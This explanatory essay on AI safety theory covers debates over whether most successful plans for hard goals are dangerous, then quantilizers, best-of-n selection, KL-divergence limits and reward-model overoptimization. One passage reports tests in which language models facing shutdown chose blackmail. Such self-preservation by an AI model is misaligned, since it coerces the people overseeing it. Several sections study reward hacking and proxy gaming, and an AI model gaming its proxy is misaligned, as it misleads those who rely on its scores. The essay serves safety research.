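Soares, who moderated Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion, commented that for the hardest goals there may be no complete plan to inspect. A complete research plan has to specify what to do after each experiment, depending on the result. Ten experiments with two possible results each give 1,024 sequences of results, and forty give more than a trillion. Soares called reasoners "a way of compressing plans" because the practical solution is to write "do some science and act on what you learn" and leave the rest to whoever carries out the plan.

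Soares therefore expects an oracle given a very hard question to find no plan, run out of time or memory, propose a plan that involves running a reasoning system, or ask for constant updates and give one unexplained instruction at a time. In the last two cases, the inspector has to decide whether to trust a reasoning system and can't tell by reading the plan. Soares allows that curing cancer might be an exception, because a huge amount of fast trial and error could be enough.

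Other commenters tested the idea on chess, asking whether a superhuman author could write a book that would let a beginner beat the world champion Magnus Carlsen. One of them followed an opening in which Black's replies are unusually predictable, and after six moves the game had only about a 20% chance of still matching the script. Others thought general principles might compress a good deal of chess skill into a book, and Soares agreed that some plans can be shortened without including a full reasoning system.

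### Turner's reply

Alex Turner wrote a doctoral thesis on why AI systems might tend to seek power. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (January 2026), Turner argued against the idea that the set of possible plans is dangerous regardless of how an AI chooses among them. Turner objected that "most successful plans are dangerous" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to sample the plans, but did not claim that powerful AI will be safe.

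The emulation example shows why. One chooser picks with equal probability among the 1,000 successful plans, which makes it a quantilizer for the top millionth of the billion plans, and its pick is dangerous 99% of the time. Another chooser also considers only successful plans, but it keeps every safe one and only one in 1,000 of the dangerous ones, as the inspector did, so its pick is dangerous about 9% of the time.

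| Chooser | Chance that its plan is dangerous | Bits for achieving the goal | KL divergence from a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful plan | 99% | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Successful and mostly safe | 9% | 19.9 | 25.5 |
| Successful and always safe | 0% | 19.9 | 26.6 |

All the choosers hit the same target, which one plan in a million meets (about 20 bits), so a measure that counts only success gives them all the same score. Their divergences differ, but the safer choosers have the higher ones because they also have to avoid the dangerous successes. A rule that allowed at most 20 bits of divergence would permit the chooser that is dangerous 99% of the time and forbid the other two.

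Bensinger did specify a way of drawing plans, with short ones more likely. For Turner, this is already an assumption about how AIs generate and select plans, which is part of their "psychology", meaning anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search algorithm. An AI that dislikes lying will settle on different plans from one that hates people, even if both succeed. A commenter pointed out that the word is a little misleading, because the argument depends on how probable each course of action is, not on what happens inside the machine.

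One comment on the earlier dialogue had already noted that "most plans" has no meaning for an infinite set without a rule for weighting the plans. Another argued that the weights depend on the form a plan has to take. If a plan to cure cancer must be a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, a mixture of tiny robots that takes over the world and then researches cancer would qualify, but it would be far more complicated than an ordinary drug. The typical bad plan would be a poison that kills both the tumor and the patient. If the plan is instead a program to run on a server, it has to gain some influence over the world before it can treat anyone, and gaining much more is then a smaller step.

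#### What the world determines

Turner agrees that the world limits which plans can work. If a hallway has a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other, both behind one-way doors, a person in the hallway can't eat both fruits, whatever they want. But the building doesn't determine which room they enter.

In the same way, the world determines how much success an AI must give up to be safe, which Turner calls the *alignment tax*. The tax is the success probability of the most reliable plan minus that of the most reliable safe plan. If these probabilities are 95% and 80%, the tax is 15 percentage points. Whether an AI will accept that reduction depends on the AI.

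If a goal has no safe route, such as torturing everyone forever, pursuing it is dangerous for any planner, and Turner accepts that the danger is then in the task. If a safe plan is easy to find and works as well as the others, the danger comes entirely from whoever chooses the plan. Turner places most cases between these extremes.

The emulation example has no tax in this strict sense, because the ten safe plans work as well as the rest. But they are harder to find. Someone drawing successful plans at random would go through about 100, on average, before reaching a safe one. A developer in a hurry might not search that long, so a goal can be dangerous in practice even when safe plans are just as reliable.

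### Counting goals and counting plans

Turner also thinks that Bensinger's argument shouldn't be called *instrumental convergence*. That term, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, refers to the idea that most goals give an AI reason to take similar actions, such as gaining power. Bensinger instead claims that, for a single hard goal, most of the random plans that would achieve it are dangerous. Turner calls this *success-conditioned convergence*.

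The clinic's ambulance shows that instrumental convergence can hold when success-conditioned convergence fails. Couriers carrying mail, food or medicine might all do better with an ambulance that can ignore traffic lights, so wanting the ambulance would be instrumentally convergent. But if the goal is to deliver medicine within a day, and a hundred ordinary vans are fast enough, few of the successful plans will use the ambulance, so success-conditioned convergence fails. If the medicine must arrive within an hour and only the ambulance is fast enough, every successful plan uses it.

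According to Turner, instrumental convergence also depends on a system's psychology, meaning how it turns goals into plans. Turner's theorems predict power-seeking only for systems that do this in certain ways, such as always taking the best available action or accepting any result that is good enough.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes apart a related chain of reasoning. Thorstad, a philosopher, separates three claims:

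- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

An agent usually cares about several things, and some of them rule out the most profitable option. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught.

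Bensinger's second reason is a form of Goal Realization. The random draw requires no claim about what agents pursue, because the forecaster keeps any plan that works and no one involved has scruples. Such a claim is needed when Bensinger applies the conclusion to an AI that may have learned to care about other things. Thorstad accepts that future systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but notes that this would include a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. The argument requires systems that care so little about human disempowerment that they would accept it to achieve their goals, and Thorstad finds no convincing argument that developers will build those.

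As part of the case, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan when somebody described it, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model would propose if nobody mentioned the danger, or if it had to achieve something no human knows how to do. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, an essay that is also skeptical of MIRI, mentions less comforting tests by the AI company Anthropic, in which language models that were told to put their goal above all else and faced being shut down fairly often chose blackmail.

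#### Throwing away what one knows

*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* uses probability to explain why the source of a plan matters. In its opening example, someone guesses how many children a new acquaintance has. They reason that the number is a non-negative integer that fits into 32 binary digits, and that almost all such integers are above a million, so the acquaintance probably has more than a million children. The mistake, which the essay calls *diagnostic dilution*, is to replace a known fact (it is a number of children) with a vaguer one that follows from it (it is a non-negative 32-digit binary integer), and then reason only from the vaguer fact.

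The essay is mainly a criticism of a different MIRI argument, that an AI able to carry out long projects will therefore try to eliminate threats. Its example is an AI that builds football stadiums, which would have to deal with unreliable suppliers and planning disputes but would not need to eliminate anyone. The same criticism applies to using the random plan to judge a real one. Bensinger's draw assumes we know only that the plan would work. Someone who also knows that the careful chooser produced it should estimate a 9% chance of danger, not 99%.

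A commenter defended MIRI by proving that ignoring a detail makes a big difference only when the detail is unusual. If 1% of all successful plans are safe and 91% of plans from some source are safe, then plans of the kind that source produces make up at most 1/91, or about 1.1%, of all successful plans. For example, mishearing "tiger" as "cat" is a serious error for an animal control officer because few of the cats they meet are tigers. On this view, someone who expects an AI's plans to be much safer than random ones has to explain why the AI is so unusual. The essay's author replied that any particular way of completing a long task is a tiny part of the general class, so it is easy to be unusual in this sense.

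Others objected to the stadium example because people already know how to build and check stadiums. They argued that for a goal beyond human ability, developers couldn't divide the work into familiar pieces or rehearse it in an accurate simulation, so they would know less about how the AI would pursue it. People also disagreed about how hard a task must be before this applies, a question Ngo pressed with a list of tasks ranging from winning at chess to taking over the galaxy.

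### The gas in two containers

Turner's reply shows that a chooser *could* favor safe plans. A critic argued in the comments on Turner's essay that this is a weak answer, because a fact about the whole set of plans can be the right explanation even when exceptions are possible in principle.

The critic's example is two equal containers of gas with an open sliding door between them. Very few arrangements of the particles have more than 55% of them on the left. With 1,000 particles the chance is roughly one in 1,400, and with 10,000 it is below one in 10²³. Someone who closes the door will therefore almost certainly fail to trap that much of the gas on the left, and a good first explanation is that such arrangements are rare. This remains a good explanation even though a device could, in principle, track every particle and open and close the door fast enough to let particles through in only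 one direction.

By analogy, the claim that "most programs that lead to brain emulation also kill everyone" might explain why a particular AI project went badly, even though a careful enough AI could have avoided that outcome. The critic argued only that a possible exception doesn't refute the analogy, without claiming that the analogy holds. Turner replied that one still shouldn't attribute the danger to the set of programs *rather than* to the way people draw from it. The critic thought it was fine to attribute it to the set as long as everyone understood that the programs were weighted equally.

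The analogy works for gas because an ordinary person closes the door without knowing where the particles are, while the device succeeds because it has that information and uses it. An AI developer is somewhere between the person and the device. Training rewards some behavior and penalizes other behavior, which gives the system some information about which plans people would reject. But people can only reward and penalize what they can recognize, and the most dangerous plans for brain emulation may be unlike anything in the training data. How far the gas analogy applies therefore depends on how well what the system learns from ordinary tasks carries over to tasks like brain emulation.

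### The program inside the plan

One reader of Bensinger's essay thought the claim about random plans was probably true but almost circular. The reader expected a typical successful plan to say something like "run this suspicious program on your computers and do what it tells you", where the program would be a powerful AI that nobody understood. The claim that such plans are dangerous would then rest on the premise that such an AI is dangerous.

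Bensinger's weighting makes such plans likely. Each extra binary digit halves a plan's weight. A plan that supplies a program might run to a million digits, while one that spelled out the whole research effort might need a billion. A plan of the shorter kind would then have 2^999,000,000 times the weight of one of the longer kind. Working plans of the longer kind would have to outnumber the shorter ones by about that factor to make up the difference.

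Bensinger denied that this made the argument circular, and saw it as one more step in explaining how a random plan kills people. Most short plans that achieve something hard enough would still be fatal, whether they act directly, build an AI, or build an AI that builds another. Bensinger also had a practical reason for talking about actions instead of programs. People who think the danger lies in the program may believe they are safe as long as it can't act by itself, and then carry out its instructions.

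That is a good reason not to trust the program's advice, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If the harm comes from an AI that starts running after somebody follows the plan, then a search process still does the damage, and the plan only starts it. One precaution would then be to reject any plan that involves running a program nobody understands. If 970 of the 990 dangerous successful plans are of that kind, rejecting them leaves 20 dangerous plans and ten safe ones, and the share of successful plans that are dangerous falls from 99% to 67%. Bensinger's three reasons would then have to explain why the remaining plans are dangerous. But if Soares is right that very hard goals require a reasoning system somewhere in the plan, the same precaution might leave no successful plans at all.

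### What the two sides can accept

Turner and Bensinger can both accept that 99% of the successful plans in the emulation example are dangerous. Turner can also grant that this would be disastrous for a chooser that cared only about success. Turner suggests that a weaker version of Bensinger's claim may be true, namely that training an AI hard for success may by default produce one that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. Bensinger can grant that the careful chooser is possible. MIRI's essay says that safety requires machinery that draws from a much narrower range of plans that are still powerful enough for the task.

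They disagree about which chooser a real AI would resemble. Bensinger thinks an even or length-weighted draw is a reasonable first guess for machine-learned systems, and that building anything like the careful chooser is an unsolved problem. Turner thinks that guess is what is in dispute, and that calling it a fact about plans hides the need to defend it.

The proportions in the example are also invented, and they affect how careful a chooser has to be. If there are 99 dangerous successes for each safe one, a chooser that keeps only one dangerous plan in 1,000 has a 9% chance of picking a dangerous plan. If there are a million for each safe one, the same chooser would pick a dangerous plan 99.9% of the time. To get back to 9%, it would have to keep only one dangerous plan in ten million.

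## What can be proved about limiting harm by limiting selection

To avoid dangerous plans, an AI has to know something about which plans are dangerous. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, looked for a safeguard that works without that knowledge. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Taylor starts from a baseline that people already trust, such as the plans a human would be likely to produce, and limits how much more likely an AI may be to choose any plan than it would be under that baseline. In this setting, a count of bits does put an upper limit on harm.

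### The quantilizer's bound

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a baseline, works as follows:

1. Rank the plans by a proxy, meaning whatever measurable score stands in for what people want.
2. Find the cut-off above which the plans have a total baseline probability of q.
3. Pick one of the plans above the cut-off at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

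For the clinic, a quantilizer with q = 1/256 picks evenly among the four best plans, which makes each of them 256 times as likely as under the baseline. In general, every plan above the cut-off becomes 1/q times as likely, and every plan below it has probability zero. A plan that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most 1/q times its baseline value.

The bound follows in two lines. Let D(a) be the baseline probability of plan a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of picking it, and h(a) the harm it would do, which is zero or more. For every plan,

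Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the baseline.

If h(a) is the chance that plan a ends in disaster, the same inequality bounds the probability of disaster. The proof does not use the proxy, so the bound holds however badly the proxy reflects what people want. The table shows the bound when a plan drawn from the baseline has a one in a million chance of disaster.

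| q | Bits | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 in a million |
| 1/32 | 5 | 32 in a million |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1/32,768 | 15 | about 1 in 30 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 20 | no limit |

Each extra bit of selection doubles the upper bound on the chance of harm. The actual chance may be much lower, since the highest-ranked plans might be no more dangerous than the rest.

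MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, applies this to an AI that hands its task to another AI. An AI told to do only well enough might build a second AI that pursues the goal without limit. For a quantilizer, building that second AI is one of the plans in the baseline. If people would propose that plan one time in a billion, a 10-bit quantilizer will choose it at most about one time in a million.

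#### The sense in which it is the best policy

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score of any policy that meets the same limit. The limit requires expected harm to stay within 1/q times the baseline's for *every possible harm*, including harms nobody has thought of.

That requirement caps each plan separately. Suppose a policy for the clinic picks the best plan half the time, which makes it 512 times as likely as under the baseline. If that plan were the only harmful one, expected harm would rise by a factor of 512 and exceed a limit of 256. So no plan's probability may exceed 256 times its baseline value. The highest-scoring policy within this cap gives the best plan 256 times its baseline probability, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This policy is the quantilizer, which samples from the top 1/256 of the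 baseline.

*When to use quantilization* points out that many similar-looking policies have no such limit. For example, an AI that maximizes a weighted sum of its proxy score and its similarity to the baseline will usually settle on a single plan. If that plan had a baseline probability of one in a trillion, the AI has made it a trillion times likelier.

The theorem assumes that nobody knows which plans are harmful. Someone who does know can do better by ruling those plans out directly, as the careful chooser does in the brain-emulation example.

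### Best-of-n

Language model developers widely use a simpler procedure, which is to draw n candidates from the baseline and keep the highest-scoring one. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considered this almost as good as a quantilizer.

Its guarantee comes from the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. If each of n candidates has a probability p of being disastrous, the chance that any of them is disastrous is at most n × p. The selected candidate is one of the n, so the same limit applies to it. With n = 1,024 and p of one in a million, that limit is again about one in a thousand. Similarly, the selected candidate's expected harm is at most n times that of a single candidate, because it can't do more harm than all the candidates put together.

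The union bound holds no matter who chooses the plan. Even an enemy who searched all 1,024 candidates for the most destructive one would find a disastrous plan only about once in a thousand attempts, because the candidates would usually include none.

#### How far best-of-n moves from the baseline

Researchers often describe best-of-n by its KL divergence, and for years many papers gave the value as

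ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 1,024 the formula gives 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula gives an upper limit, not the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more candidates can at most make the process always return the better output, a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so unlikely that the candidates seldom include duplicates, as with long texts.

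A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 has a KL divergence of 10 bits and best-of-1,024 has at most 8.6, but both have the same ceiling on harm. The ceiling depends on the largest ratio of any option's new probability to its old one, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio across options. Limiting that average protects people much less than limiting the largest ratio. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds best-of-n using Rényi divergences, a family of measures that range from the average to the worst case. In the worst case, the bound is log₂ n, which is 10 bits here.

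Taylor's theorem implies that a quantilizer should do at least as well as best-of-n for the same ceiling. The difference is small, since a fresh draw from the baseline beats the quantilizer's pick about once in 2,048 times and beats the best of 1,024 about once in 1,025.

### What the guarantee needs

The ceiling is a multiple of the baseline's harm, so somebody has to know that the baseline is safe. In the clinic example, a quarter of all plans take the ambulance off duty, so a cap of 2 bits or more guarantees nothing about the ambulance. Testing for rare disasters is slow. To be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million, a tester would need to draw about three million plans, find no disaster among them, and be able to recognize a disastrous plan on sight.

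The baseline's harms must also be small before any offsetting benefits are counted. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits a plan's true value into the proxy score and a hidden remainder. Suppose the remainder is −100 for 1% of plans, +100 for another 1%, and zero for the rest. The remainder averages zero across the baseline, so people who rely on the baseline notice nothing wrong. But a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% by proxy score might keep exactly the plans with a remainder of −100.

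Carey worked out which strategy has the best guaranteed result in each case:

| The hidden remainder | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Can be very bad but has a limit on how good it is | Quantilizing |
| Can be very good but has a limit on how bad it is | Maximizing the proxy or copying the baseline |
| Has no limit either way | Copying the baseline |

*When to use quantilization* treats a fully general, autonomous task as the last case, since ordinary actions can have enormous consequences that nobody foresees.

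The proof covers a single choice whose harm depends only on the plan picked. Over repeated choices the factor can compound, as *SPoRt* (2025) shows for controllers that act many times. A controller allowed to double the probability of any action at each of ten steps can raise the chance of a violation by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

#### The cap has to be real

Every stage of selection counts toward the cap, including selection by people. If somebody asks a best-of-1,024 system for 20 plans and uses the one they like most, the plan is a choice among 20,480 candidates, which raises the ceiling from about 0.1% to about 2%.

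The guarantee therefore applies to the sampling procedure, not to the plan. Suppose a stranger gives the clinic the plan ranked fourth out of 1,024, which scores 8 bits. A quantilizer with q = 1/256 could have produced it. So could someone who wanted a driver to pass the warehouse during the change of guards and searched all the plans for a respectable one that did so. The plan and its score would be the same in both cases. With the quantilizer, the chance of a harmful plan is at most 256 times the baseline's. That bound doesn't apply to the second case, because the person chose the plan for the harm it would do.

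A low score doesn't help either, because a saboteur could deliberately submit the plan at rank 512, which scores only 1 bit. Anyone relying on the ceiling therefore needs to know the baseline, how many candidates the system drew, and whether anyone discarded earlier results. They can learn this by running the procedure themselves or by trusting whoever ran it, but not by studying the plan.

### How much usefulness survives

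The inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q applies to good results as much as to bad ones. If the baseline succeeds at a task with probability s, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most s/q. With a 10-bit cap, a quantilizer can easily solve a task that people would solve once in 100 tries. If people would solve the task only once in a million tries, the quantilizer will succeed at most about once in a thousand.

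To succeed nearly every time, the system needs q to be no larger than s. The ceiling on its chance of disaster is then at least the baseline's chance of disaster divided by the baseline's chance of success. Suppose the baseline's chance of disaster is one in a million. If one baseline plan in a thousand succeeds, the ceiling can be as low as one in a thousand, but if only one in a million succeeds, the ceiling is 100% and the guarantee rules nothing out. The method is therefore best suited to tasks at which the baseline succeeds much more often than it causes disasters. The hardest tasks, where people most want help from a powerful AI, may not meet that condition.

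For more modest tasks, a small amount of selection can achieve much of the possible improvement. Beirami and colleagues proved that the best of n candidates beats a fresh baseline draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. It gets close to that limit when ties are rare.

| Candidates | Highest possible win rate | Ceiling on harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 × baseline |
| 9 | 90% | 9 × baseline |
| 99 | 99% | 99 × baseline |
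| 999 | 99.9% | 999 × baseline |

Going from 9 candidates to 999 raises the win rate by less than ten percentage points but multiplies the ceiling on harm by 111. However, the win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner is, and for some tasks nearly all the value comes from a rare breakthrough.

#### Early tests

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a test in a small simulated grid. Some tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and a faulty tile displayed a reward of 1 but gave a true reward of 0. An ordinary learning agent got stuck on the faulty tile. A quantilizing agent collected a similar displayed reward but a much higher true reward, although its results varied more.

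Carey tried three computer games with flawed proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward, so an agent that maximized the proxy leaned until it fell over. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the top-scoring fraction of recorded human play. They beat the proxy-maximizing agents in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings only in the hopping game. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three to meet the theorem's conditions. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks is stronger than these results support.

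### Refinements and tests since 2025

Recent work on best-of-n mostly studies how answers can get worse as the number of candidates grows, a more ordinary failure than disaster. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score because of an error in the proxy. Best-of-n will pick such an answer about 1% of the time with 100 candidates and about 63% of the time with 10,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyzed this trade-off in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* and proved that best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows as √n times the proxy's typical error on baseline answers, because more candidates are also more likely to include a misjudged one. They proved that this growth can happen, so no choice of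 n both avoids it and is large enough for every problem. Even with the best n, the shortfall can be proportional to the error raised to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 would then give a shortfall of about 0.01.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. It sets a threshold score and multiplies each answer's baseline probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the caution setting is 0.005. The threshold is then 0.9, and the factor rises from zero at the threshold to 20 at a perfect score. Extra candidates make the method follow this rule more exactly, but they don't raise the maximum factor. By the argument for quantilizers, expected harm is therefore at most 20 times the baseline's.

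Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. As n increased, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the accuracy of their method leveled off. They proved that their method's shortfall can stay proportional to the error, so an error of 0.001 leads to a shortfall of about 0.001, again ignoring constants. That result requires choosing a setting based on the size of the error, which users may not know. *From Curiosity to Caution* also uses pessimism to stop best-of-n from getting worse as n grows.

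Other refinements change how the winner is chosen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to stop selection at the point beyond which more of it lowers the true reward. Its Soft Best-of-n picks the winner at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance. Its Best-of-Poisson randomizes the number of draws, and with its parameter λ set to 99, no answer becomes more than λ + 1 = 100 times as likely as under the baseline. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly resamples the candidates and returns the answer that wins most often. All these methods return an answer the baseline produced, so the union bound still applies, with the total or average number of draws in place of n.

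Some developers apply a safety filter before choosing the highest-scoring output. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) separates *contamination*, the unsafe outputs that the filter lets through, from *amplification*, the extra weight that choosing by score can give them. Limiting selection reduces only amplification. Suppose one output in a million is disastrous, and a filter blocks 90% of outputs but none of the disastrous ones. One in 100,000 of the outputs that pass is then disastrous, which is ten times the original rate. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 outputs that pass could raise the chance of a disastrous one to one in 1,000.

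#### From sampling to training

All these procedures draw candidates, and the number of draws they need grows quickly with the number of bits. A 10-bit quantilizer needs about 1,024 draws for each plan, and a 30-bit one about a billion. A developer would therefore like to train a network that behaves like a quantilizer without the draws. In a 2026 discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of a different approach called this an open problem. Carey had already encountered part of this problem in experiments, because the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer and the trained networks only approximated one.

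*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for training. It groups possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective and assumes that, within each group, training can multiply the probability of the dangerous predictors by at most a fixed factor. The argument for this assumption is that the objective rewards accurate and coherent predictions, so nothing in it favors dangerous predictors. The bound is only as reliable as this assumption about how training behaves, whereas a quantilizer's factor of 1/q follows from how it selects, which anyone who runs the procedure can check.

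## Why equal amounts of selection can do unequal damage

Quantilizers and best-of-n cap how much more likely any single output can become, but a limit on KL divergence does not. Two systems with the same KL divergence can therefore pose very different risks.

### What an average allows

Suppose one baseline output in a million is disastrous. Sort all outputs into two groups, disastrous and harmless, and let p be the baseline's chance of a disastrous one and a the new system's chance. Sorting outputs into groups can only lower a KL divergence, because it hides any differences within each group. The system's full divergence K therefore satisfies

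K ≥ a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

With p at one in a million and a at 0.48, the first term is 0.48 × 13.08 = 6.28 and the second is −0.34, for a total of about 5.9 nats. If all we know is that a system has moved 5.9 nats from its baseline, its chance of disaster could be as high as 48%. It would reach that limit by making every disastrous output 480,000 times as likely and scaling down all the others by the same factor.

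Best-of-1,024 also moves about 5.9 nats when its candidates are rarely identical. But it can't make any output more than 1,024 times as likely, so its chance of disaster stays at about 0.1%.

| Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 5.93 | 48% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

Even a limit of 0.01 nats allows a higher chance of disaster than best-of-1,024 does, although best-of-1,024 moves almost 600 times as far. These are worst cases, and a system gets near them only if something steers it toward the disastrous outputs, such as a proxy that scores them highly.

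### Experiments with a stand-in for human judgment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes as a system optimizes a proxy harder. Their proxies were reward models, networks trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

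The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower the score. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The group chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

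The curves imply different margins for error. The whole gain is lost at 4 times the peak's divergence with best-of-n, and at e² (about 7.4) times the peak's divergence with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also took far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare how much optimization different methods apply. A model can change in ways that increase divergence without affecting its proxy or gold score. A very small change in the right place can also alter its behavior a great deal. The methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them by proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

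The study measured average quality, not rare disasters, and its gold model was a stand-in for people. The models were too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately, and the researchers warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

#### Later experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

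Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the divergence K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds log M, further selection risks picking out the proxy's errors. The peak scores in their experiments closely followed the predicted √log M. By this formula, more data helps slowly, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

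The pattern held for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. This is good evidence that KL divergence is a useful guide to average quality when the setup stays the same. The earlier warning about comparing methods still applies, because Aouad and colleagues did not train a model by reinforcement learning, and actual training had used so much divergence in 2022.

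#### Where the proxy is wrong

Even when the method and the divergence stay the same, the result depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. Suppose a quantilizer picks among the four clinic plans with the highest proxy scores, which is a divergence of 8 bits. If the proxy scrambles the order of the worst 512 plans but ranks the rest correctly, the quantilizer still picks from the best four. Another proxy misjudges only eight plans, but because it swaps the best four with the worst four, the quantilizer always picks one of the worst.

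*Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. The divergence is the same whichever outputs the proxy scores wrongly, but errors about the best outputs cause most of the damage. With such errors, performance can look acceptable at a small divergence and collapse at a larger one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the opposite case, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting harder does no damage.

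*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) combines the divergence with a second number, the proxy's average squared error. It proves that the loss from using the proxy depends on this error and on how weakly training penalizes divergence. But the proof assumes that the errors average to zero, so it doesn't cover a proxy that consistently overrates a certain kind of answer.

### Errors with heavy tails

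The size of a proxy's rarest errors can matter more than how often it errs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as the true value plus an error and examines what happens when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential decline. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution has light tails.

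Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ under the baseline, and a new policy raises it to 10/t. These errors add at least t × 10/t = 10 to the average proxy score, whatever t is, but the policy's divergence from the baseline shrinks as t grows. The last column shows the most that the same divergence could add to the average if proxy scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

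| Errors larger than | Baseline chance | New chance | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.07 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 0.008 |

With a large enough t, a policy can reach any average proxy score while its divergence from the baseline stays as close to zero as one likes. The policy behaves like the baseline almost all the time, so the true value hardly changes if it has light tails. A limit on the largest ratio of the policy's probabilities to the baseline's would prevent this. Even the policy in the first row makes large errors ten million times as likely, while best-of-1,024 can't make any outcome more than 1,024 times as likely.

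The title comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the theorem, "catastrophic" means only that the system ends up no better than its baseline despite an enormous proxy score, not that it does any harm.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. So they tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings that would get extreme scores from one of these models. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They had not searched every possible string, and future reward models may behave differently.

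Gao's group saw a decline even though the tails were light. Kwa's group thinks this is probably because the errors and the true value are not independent. They describe a case where the proxy misjudges only answers of middling value, but sometimes by a lot. The highest proxy scores then go to middling answers with large errors, so selecting harder never reaches the excellent ones.

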